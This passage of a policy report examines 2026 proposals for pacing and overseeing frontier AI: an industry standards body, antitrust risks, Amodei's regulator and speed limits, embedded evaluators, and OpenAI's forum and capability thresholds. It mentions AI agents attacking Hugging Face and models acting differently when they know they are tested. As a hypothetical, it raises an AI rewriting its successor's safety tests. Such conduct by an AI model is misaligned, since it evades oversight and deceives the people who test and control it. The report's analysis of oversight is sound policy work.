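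The companies had kept the industry funding and common standards from Hassabis's plan but dropped the federal overseer, and they had not announced any way to make testing compulsory. FINRA can punish a brokerage because the law requires the brokerage to be a member and the SEC backs FINRA's decisions. Without compulsory membership or a federal regulator's backing, SAFA could publish a finding against a member or expel it, but the member could still release models.

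Possible leaders included former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The group was also considering Paul Christiano as a scientific adviser. He sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advised the government's testing centre. Few people understand frontier AI well enough for such a post, and many of them have ties to the labs. The list was preliminary, and the group had not yet approached everyone on it.

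Other developers worried about being shut out. The working group expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round of assessments, though SAFA could include them if their models reached its thresholds. Some people in the industry feared that open-source developers would have little say in rules that might later bind them. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He said he also wanted guardrails but objected to who was writing them and whose interests they protected. Hassabis had proposed board seats for open-source representatives, which would partly address this complaint if the companies adopted the idea.

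### What antitrust law allows

Gomez's "cartel" charge also has a legal side, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bars competitors from agreeing to reduce their industry's output. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a joint slowdown could look like an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover only part of the risk.

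Amodei acknowledged the problem in a 12 September essay that called for a slowdown and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Six days after the essay, four paying subscribers sued the companies in federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They argue that a coordinated slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions, and cite the chief executives' public statements of support as evidence of an agreement.

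*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own. Yet in the two-developer game, a developer benefits from taking care only when its rival is also bound to do so. If the plaintiffs are right, companies would need a public law to bind them all, since a statute would not be a private agreement between competitors.

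Competition officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, thought that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already left room for safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, also thought genuine safety collaboration needed no exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

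The officials' position would protect some parts of Hassabis's plan better than others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, which said that companies could generally share technical information about threats without raising antitrust concerns but did not extend that assurance to prices, output or strategic plans. By analogy, a standards body could probably circulate test methods and incident reports, but the statement doesn't settle whether its members could agree on release dates or the pace of development. The power to coordinate a slowdown is therefore the part of the plan most vulnerable to an antitrust lawsuit.

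Lawyers disagree about how exposed the proposal is to antitrust law. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output, and that the law permits restraints that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have made their position harder by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a side effect. The article also cites a case in which the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, while working together on emissions technology, they agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies would be in a stronger position if they agreed on a minimum level of safety than if they agreed not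 to exceed one.

Federal oversight could have reduced the risk. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to stock exchanges' fixed commissions because Congress had given the SEC power to supervise them. Without an overseer, SAFA would have no comparable defence. The companies gained some political protection on 29 September, when six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the accord might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. But the accord cannot change the Sherman Act, and subscribers could still sue. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether such cooperation needed special protection.

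### The position in December

Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). On 30 November he endorsed Prime Minister Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, as reported in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. It is unclear whether SAFA has formally started work; its planned launch window runs into early 2027.

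The US government has meanwhile taken up some of the same tasks. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Two of them would rely on independent organisations to check the models, so an industry-funded body might still certify those organisations, but the government would decide whether to block a release.

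## Amodei's proposal: government power to block models, and a slower pace

The bills in Congress would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model, a power Dario Amodei has been asking for since he published an essay in June 2026. He went further in two later essays. In September he called for the whole industry to slow down, and on 30 November he called for the law to also cover training and internal use, and to limit how quickly AI models could help build their successors.

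### June: a regulator like the one for aircraft

Until the spring of 2026, Anthropic mainly asked for transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. It backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might become dangerous but not what form the danger would take, so a detailed law would probably have aimed at the wrong things. Anthropic had the same problem with its own voluntary rules. If a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, he thinks, it may well spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that hardly matter and leave some of the biggest risks off the list. These mistakes are harder to fix in a law than in a company's own rules, because legislatures are slow to amend statutes.

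Claude Mythos Preview convinced Amodei that the dangers were now clear enough for binding rules. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to modern life but can kill many people if their makers are careless. He bases his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it and can ground the aircraft later if a fault appears. Large models would have to be tested in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Either a government agency or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests. Officials could then block or reverse a release.

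The comparison with aircraft works less well when a release has to be reversed. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Any decision to block an open model effectively has to be made before its release.

Officials with this power could also use it against a company they dislike. Amodei would confine it to the four risks and require protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He worries that neither governments nor companies can safely control AI alone. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models with few published rules. Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. A statute could therefore limit a power that officials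 were already using.

Safeguards against abuse can also make the power to block models hard to use when it is needed. A company could use the legal process for overturning a vindictive order to delay a justified one. In the autumn, Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft leaked. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin objected that the bill seemed to set an enormously high bar for blocking a model.

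### September: slowing the whole frontier

In late July more than 1,100 people, including Amodei, signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nearly half of them were from Anthropic. They wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow progress across the frontier deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They left open whether anyone should use these tools. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as controlling when AIs above a certain capability are developed in a given country or worldwide. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with American regulation, although its earlier plan had put international coordination first.

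Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a large group of agents could go badly wrong. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with goals no better than those of OpenAI's agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He doesn't show how he arrived at those figures, so they are best read as one well-placed person's fear.

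He now supports a slower pace, though he saw no point in one in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. He explains that the models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them to learn how to control later ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave, and researchers can learn from it. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend it on safety. Training would continue, but companies would have to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would have to confirm that they had.

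His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

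Amodei thinks regulation would be the best way to slow frontier AI development, because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that laws take time, so companies should set standards together in the meantime. He is much less confident about the third step, an international speed limit on AI self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compares this limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles, and places it at the very edge of what is possible.

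### What embedded evaluators can see

An outsider who tests only the finished model learns little about how its developer used it before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise during that earlier use. Those risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether it monitors every place where a model is running. A test of the finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Companies publish long reports on their models, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

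On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when a question depends on them.

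METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified, without revealing what was removed. These terms followed a hard negotiation. As late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

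Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Those supervisors report to a public authority that can order a bank to change its practices. METR reports to the public and can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on whether customers, investors or officials act on what it publishes. A law letting officials block a model would provide the authority that METR lacks.

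By December two companies had announced evaluators of this general kind, on very different terms.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with more limited access than METR |
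| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months; talks mainly to pre-approved staff |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring | First phase covers one training run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

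Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the company's choice of assessors but concludes that their access falls short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

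Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement.

### What they cannot establish

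Six people can't read everything that a frontier laboratory produces. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that large banks are examined by whole teams using procedures established over decades. Evaluators can use AI for some of the reading, but the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to rely on it heavily and found the results unreliable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, saying that the analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

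An evaluator can confirm that a company followed its safety procedures, but this doesn't show that the procedures are good enough. Apollo and OpenAI have found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, so even an honest test with full access may give a misleading result. An evaluator inside one company also can't confirm that its rivals are slowing down. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. This protects trade secrets, but it presumably makes it harder for METR to make the comparison between the two companies that a joint slowdown would require.

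Some critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent, since the companies choose them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* notes that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. It adds that Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. The connection to METR is indirect and doesn't show that METR's findings are biased. A contract of that size would be harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own condition that evaluators shouldn't depend on it financially. A public body could remove much of the doubt by choosing the evaluators.

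### November: the law reaches inside the company

The third essay, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Much of this repeats the earlier essays, but the law would now apply earlier in a model's life. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account, describes a law that would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally. The government could block training, internal use or commercial release. The law would have covered the internal research model behind the Hugging Face attack.

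The June plan would have let federal law replace state law on the specific safety functions it covered. The framework that Amodei's company published alongside the essay called for this replacement to be "surgical". By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies that obeyed it to remain open to lawsuits over harm they cause through carelessness.

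The newest part of Amodei's proposal is a speed limit. He would have Congress impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s Not Enough*. Without a limit, a model that speeds up research shortens the time to its successor, which may shorten the next cycle further. A compulsory wait would set a minimum length for each cycle. A 90-day wait would allow about four cycles a year, and a 60-day wait about six.

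A company could partly get round the limit by making each new model a bigger advance, and it could keep using older models for research during the wait. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as a new model.

Anthropic says it has already adopted a weaker version. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), another partisan account, the company waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier for research on future models, except for safety work. That would allow up to 26 rounds a year. The wait would add little to a four-month development cycle, but if AI cut development to one week, it would take up two thirds of the cycle. The rule therefore does little at present and would matter most if AI self-improvement accelerated.

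Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", since the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Still, six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, and he said in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

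### Waiting for a threshold

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and their colleagues respond to the employees' statement in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They would prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. They find evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but think it is less clear how much this would accelerate capabilities or whether it would cause severe risks. They would first specify thresholds at which automated research is likely to become severely dangerous. If a developer crossed one, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research and towards making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI.

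They think some preparation has to begin now, because the government can't act on a threshold that nobody can measure. They recommend giving officials more information about automated research and more capacity to understand it, and developing technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other. They also fear that an unprepared government would respond to public anger with crude measures, such as broad bans on new data centres. Their recommendations are meant to impose little burden or bring clear benefits even if automated research never becomes dangerous.

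Amodei's waiting period would apply to every powerful new model, whether or not anyone had shown it to be dangerous. If the fears are exaggerated, it would cause more unnecessary delay than the Fist and Khan plan, but it depends less on measuring the danger in time. Under the Fist and Khan plan, companies might cross the threshold before anyone notices. Incentives may also be too weak at the threshold, because a company close to automating its research could expect a very large reward for continuing.

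### Does Anthropic gain from its own proposal?

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees that commercial competition can produce a dangerous race. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei set the pace, because Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The Decoder reported that the company had filed a draft for the share sale in early June, the month of the first essay. By 1 December it had gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hot Air. Costly rules could keep newcomers out, and an equal slowdown for all companies would tend to keep the leader ahead.

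Several of Amodei's proposals would nevertheless put some burden on Anthropic. An established company looking for protection would normally want a single weak federal law and immunity from lawsuits, and he now opposes both. The speed limit would also most restrict companies that rely heavily on AI for research, and Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of its own AI development work. The leaked draft bill is evidence on the other side, since it would have overridden significant parts of state law. Karpf's objection is strongest against the voluntary second step, in which companies would agree on limits among themselves. It is weaker against a law that legislators write and a public agency enforces, although companies would certainly lobby over the details.

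Calvin complains more broadly that Anthropic keeps racing while it calls for restraint. He cites a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. Amodei answered with decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt the company, but thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

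Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" underlies this exchange. He believes that a successful company can make safe practices attractive to its rivals, partly because talented recruits choose employers based on those practices. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice persuaded them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He says this works best for the leading company, but leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic thereby encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. He notes that even Amodei thinks a company can set an example from second place.

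### Too little, or unnecessary

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, and Casar thinks slowing its development is not enough. Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on others continuing development, so Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. Mowshowitz also finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident that safe development is possible, or that Anthropic would recognise if it were not.

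Mowshowitz supports most of the five principles but doubts that they would restrain a determined company. A developer could write a risk report that meets the letter of the law but reveals little. He says Anthropic itself keeps one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another as its real policy. An audit would help only if the auditor could reject the report and rejection stopped the company from going ahead.

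Another critic, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, saw no cause for concern when Anthropic warned about recursive self-improvement in June. He told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that AI writing more code shows that it is helpful, and that progress may or may not speed up. Anthropic's later figures weaken this objection somewhat, but they come from the company itself, and a model can lead many research tasks without causing runaway self-improvement. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure where the frontier is, so it is hard to tell whether it has slowed. He still prefers pacing to a pause.

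Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Amodei's rivals Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, all expressed support for the September plan. Their general support doesn't show whether their companies would slow research or only releases. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of that model, but the developer can still use it to build a stronger one. Amodei's November plan would also restrict that internal use.

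President Trump opposes both pacing and binding regulation, so such a law would probably need enough votes to override his veto. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. An override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for the law, it would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures have better prospects, such as stronger protection of models against theft and mandatory incident reporting to Congress.

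## Altman's and OpenAI's proposal: a US-led forum and capability thresholds

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began with international agreement, which Amodei leaves until last and has the least confidence in. In a Financial Times article on 1 July 2026, Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would give countries access to the best AI models if they followed its safety rules. In a September document, OpenAI proposed common technical standards under which models would not need anyone's approval. In another document, published in November, it argued that developers should have to demonstrate safeguards before going beyond certain levels of capability. OpenAI's position on whether anyone should be able to stop a developer differs from one document to the next.

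### July: access in return for safety

Altman had asked for something similar before. Fortune (2024) reported that he wanted a US-led coalition to keep authoritarian governments from taking the lead in AI. By February 2026 he was speaking of a regulator. According to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026*, he said the world may need "something like an IAEA" (International Atomic Energy Agency) that could respond rapidly as circumstances changed. On 17 June he joined the G7 leaders in Évian, France, where President Trump and his officials discussed a US-led effort to coordinate global standards (Axios, *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules*, 2026). The Financial Times article followed two weeks later.

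Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would sit on the forum. They would agree on safety standards and provide impartial analysis of what models can do and how dangerous they are. The forum would also make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

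Countries and companies would qualify separately. Altman (2026), in *هكذا يمكن أن نجعل الذكاء الاصطناعي آمناً للجميع*, an Arabic translation of his article, writes that a country would earn membership by keeping the forum's rules. Companies in that country would then undergo regular audits and certification to get dependable access to advanced systems. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026), in *Σαμ Άλτμαν*, interprets this to mean that only compliant countries and companies would get the most advanced models. If so, a careful company in a country that stayed out would not qualify, and it would complain to its government.

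Altman gives two reasons for tying access to safety. Misuse of AI by anyone could do serious harm, so he thinks the whole world has an interest in everyone following the standards. He also expects that without global standards, the only option left would be strict limits on AI, perhaps imposed by each country separately. He suggests starting with the countries at the G7 summit, and insists that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

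Withholding access works well against a customer, since a bank that failed its audit would lose a model it depended on. It works less well against a developer such as OpenAI, which can't lose access to its own model. Altman says the forum could also govern the laboratories and protect them from commercial pressure to race, but he doesn't say what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Member countries could keep its products out of their markets, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reads the plan that way. A market ban would hurt a company that sells worldwide, but it would do little about a model that the company used only for its own research.

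Analysts at Brookings argued that the G7 should accept the companies' offer to help set standards, but that governments and civil society should also help write them and there should be some way to enforce them.

### What happened when Washington cut off access

The United States had already restricted access to models without a forum. In June, the Commerce Department ordered limits on foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both. It restored Fable 5 in the week of Altman's article, after reaching an agreement with the government, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026). OpenAI agreed to offer its next models, GPT-5.6, first to partners that the government had approved. Axios attributes both interventions to fears about cyberattacks.

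This is good evidence that access gives the US government leverage. Customers use these models on computers the developer controls, so the developer can cut off their access without on-site inspections.

But a single government department made the decision, and the foreign customers had broken no international rule, because none existed. Allies could reasonably worry that Washington would do the same during a trade dispute. ECO sees a tension between Altman's wish to spread the benefits of AI and the central role he gives the United States. At Évian, President Emmanuel Macron of France urged the Americans to share their most advanced AI. SecurityWeek quotes an observer who described "general anxiety" in Europe about relying on other countries for important infrastructure. Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the summit that democracies should also produce "the second most capable AI". If a company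 outside the United States built it, allies would have an alternative to American suppliers.

A forum could make access more secure than it was in June by setting rules for when a member may lose access and giving members a right of appeal. The rules would have to bind the Commerce Department as well, and Altman doesn't say whether they would.

A small example shows how much secure access matters. Suppose that access to the best models is worth 10 to a country, following the forum's rules is a burden of 2, and a freely downloadable alternative is worth 6. If access is secure, joining is worth 10 − 2 = 8, so the country joins. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that Washington cuts off the country despite its compliance, and that the country relies so heavily on American models that it would then have nothing. Joining is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6, the same as staying out. If the country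 could switch to the alternative at once, joining would be worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 − 2 = 7.2, and it would still gain by joining. Allies therefore have a reason to keep a second supplier even inside the forum.

The leverage also depends on the American lead. If the alternative improves until it is worth 8, joining brings no advantage, even when access is perfectly secure. Every cut-off in access gives other countries a reason to invest in that alternative.

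### How far the analogies hold

Altman compares the forum to the IAEA, civil aviation and international financial standards. Neither the IAEA nor the bodies in the other two fields can do everything he wants the forum to do, and they rely on others for most of their power.

Altman points out that rival powers founded the IAEA early in the Cold War. It began work in 1957, and its main bargain came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to build them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The agency's inspectors check that promise by comparing a country's records of uranium and plutonium with what they find, sealing containers, installing cameras and taking samples that can reveal undeclared work. If a country breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The agency can't close a plant or impose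 sanctions, so it relies on the Council and on suppliers who refuse to sell to countries without inspections. The board reported North Korea in 1993. The country announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

This is the closest precedent for trading access for compliance, but the treaty let five countries keep their weapons and accept inspections largely by choice. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree partly because the rules restrained other countries more than themselves. A similar arrangement for AI would apply mainly to the countries that buy frontier models, not those that build them, although much of the danger arises where companies build and test the models. Nuclear material is also scarce, and inspectors can weigh it, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it and leave the original intact. SiliconANGLE adds that inspectors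 can physically examine an enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens inside a data centre.

In civil aviation, a UN agency called the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards for aircraft, crews and airports. Each country certifies its own airlines and normally accepts other countries' certificates if they meet the minimum. ICAO audits the national regulators, but it can't ground an aircraft. Individual governments enforce the standards, because they control who may land. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign regulators, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. The European Union bans airlines it considers unsafe.

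Altman's plan to certify both countries and companies closely resembles aviation regulation. But an airline needs foreign regulators' consent to land abroad, while a developer can use its model for research at home without it. Aviation regulators also learned much of what they know from crashes, whereas the people who want AI standards hope to prevent the first disaster. And an aircraft design stays in service for decades, while AI developers replace their best models within months.

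Altman doesn't say which financial standards he means. The best known come from the Basel Committee, where central banks and regulators agree on how much capital a bank needs to absorb losses. The committee has no legal power, so its members write the standards into national law and review each other's versions. A bank's core capital must be at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. Banks also need a buffer of another 2.5%, and must restrict dividends and bonuses if they dip into it. National law thus turns a non-binding technical standard into a threshold with automatic consequences.

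Basel has also gone wrong. In rules agreed in 2004, the committee let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their assets were, and a bank that judged its assets safe needed less capital. Many banks turned out to have too little capital in the 2008 financial crisis. AI developers that chose their own tests would be similarly tempted to pick ones that made their systems look safe. Bank regulators also have accounting rules for measuring capital, while AI evaluators have nothing comparable for most of the properties they care about.

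### September: standards that approve nothing

On 21 September, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI again asked the United States to lead, but on a more modest project. It wanted countries to develop common technical standards for frontier AI, especially for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI worries that each country will otherwise test models and report incidents in its own way. As NDTV Profit explains, governments that define an incident differently will have trouble comparing risks or responding to cross-border threats. Expertise is also very uneven, since few countries have frontier AI companies. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), OpenAI thinks these problems affect both open and closed models.

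The standards would cover three subjects:

- **Measurement of self-improvement.** Companies would report progress relevant to it in the same way, including how much research AI systems do autonomously. At present some companies count any contribution by AI to improving a model as self-improvement, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous work, according to an Associated Press report cited in Mint's *AI could become ‘a danger to people’*. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the development work that Claude leads is therefore hard to compare with anything a rival might publish.
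- **Human oversight.** The standards would identify which automated research processes should trigger immediate human review. One candidate might be an AI system that rewrites the safety tests for its own successor.
- **Incident reporting.** Companies and governments would classify, track and report incidents in a common way, with shared levels of severity.

OpenAI also wants secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, to warn each other of weaknesses and threats.

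CAISI, the American testing centre, would develop the standards with national industry bodies and the AI safety institutes of other countries. OpenAI names institutes in Australia, Canada, Germany, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India and the United Kingdom. Many of these institutes could already work together through an international network for AI measurement that CAISI set up in 2024. The list does not include China, and *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust the United States to define standards for everyone.

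OpenAI's argument for American leadership may not reassure Beijing. OpenAI says the standards shouldn't favour particular countries, as Constantin reports. But it also says the United States should lead because of its "privileged global network position" in finance, trade, defence and technology. According to Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards*, OpenAI adds that advanced AI could strengthen the networks that America and its allies already have. A government outside those networks could take this as a reason not to take part.

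The standards would not include licensing or mandatory review, and only national law could make them binding. The arrangement does not include the certificates that Altman had proposed in July, which offered access as a reward.

OpenAI has asked for firmer rules within the United States. Its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), called for compulsory evaluations by CAISI, though without the power to stop a release. Zvi found it unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggested that a model was too dangerous to deploy. Review is currently voluntary, so a less willing company could decline, but Altman has described OpenAI's participation as a matter of course. Asked about the government's examination of GPT-6 Astra, he told Axios, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

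On 9 September, less than two weeks before the standards paper, OpenAI had gone further by promising to advocate international approaches to determining "when and how development should slow or stop". Two days after the paper, Altman told the UN Security Council that safety techniques have to advance at least as fast as models' capabilities, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman avertizează la ONU asupra riscurilor AI*. A technical standard could show that safety had fallen behind, but making a developer wait would require an additional rule.

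### November: thresholds that developers must pass

OpenAI proposed such a rule in November, in a statement called "People must remain in control of the future". It sets out two principles for common standards on superintelligence.

The first is that there should be limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence becomes. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues exactly the goals its makers intended, if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

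The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and by other evaluations. A developer approaching the first threshold would have to show that people can still monitor its models. If it succeeded, it could continue to the next threshold, where the requirements might differ.

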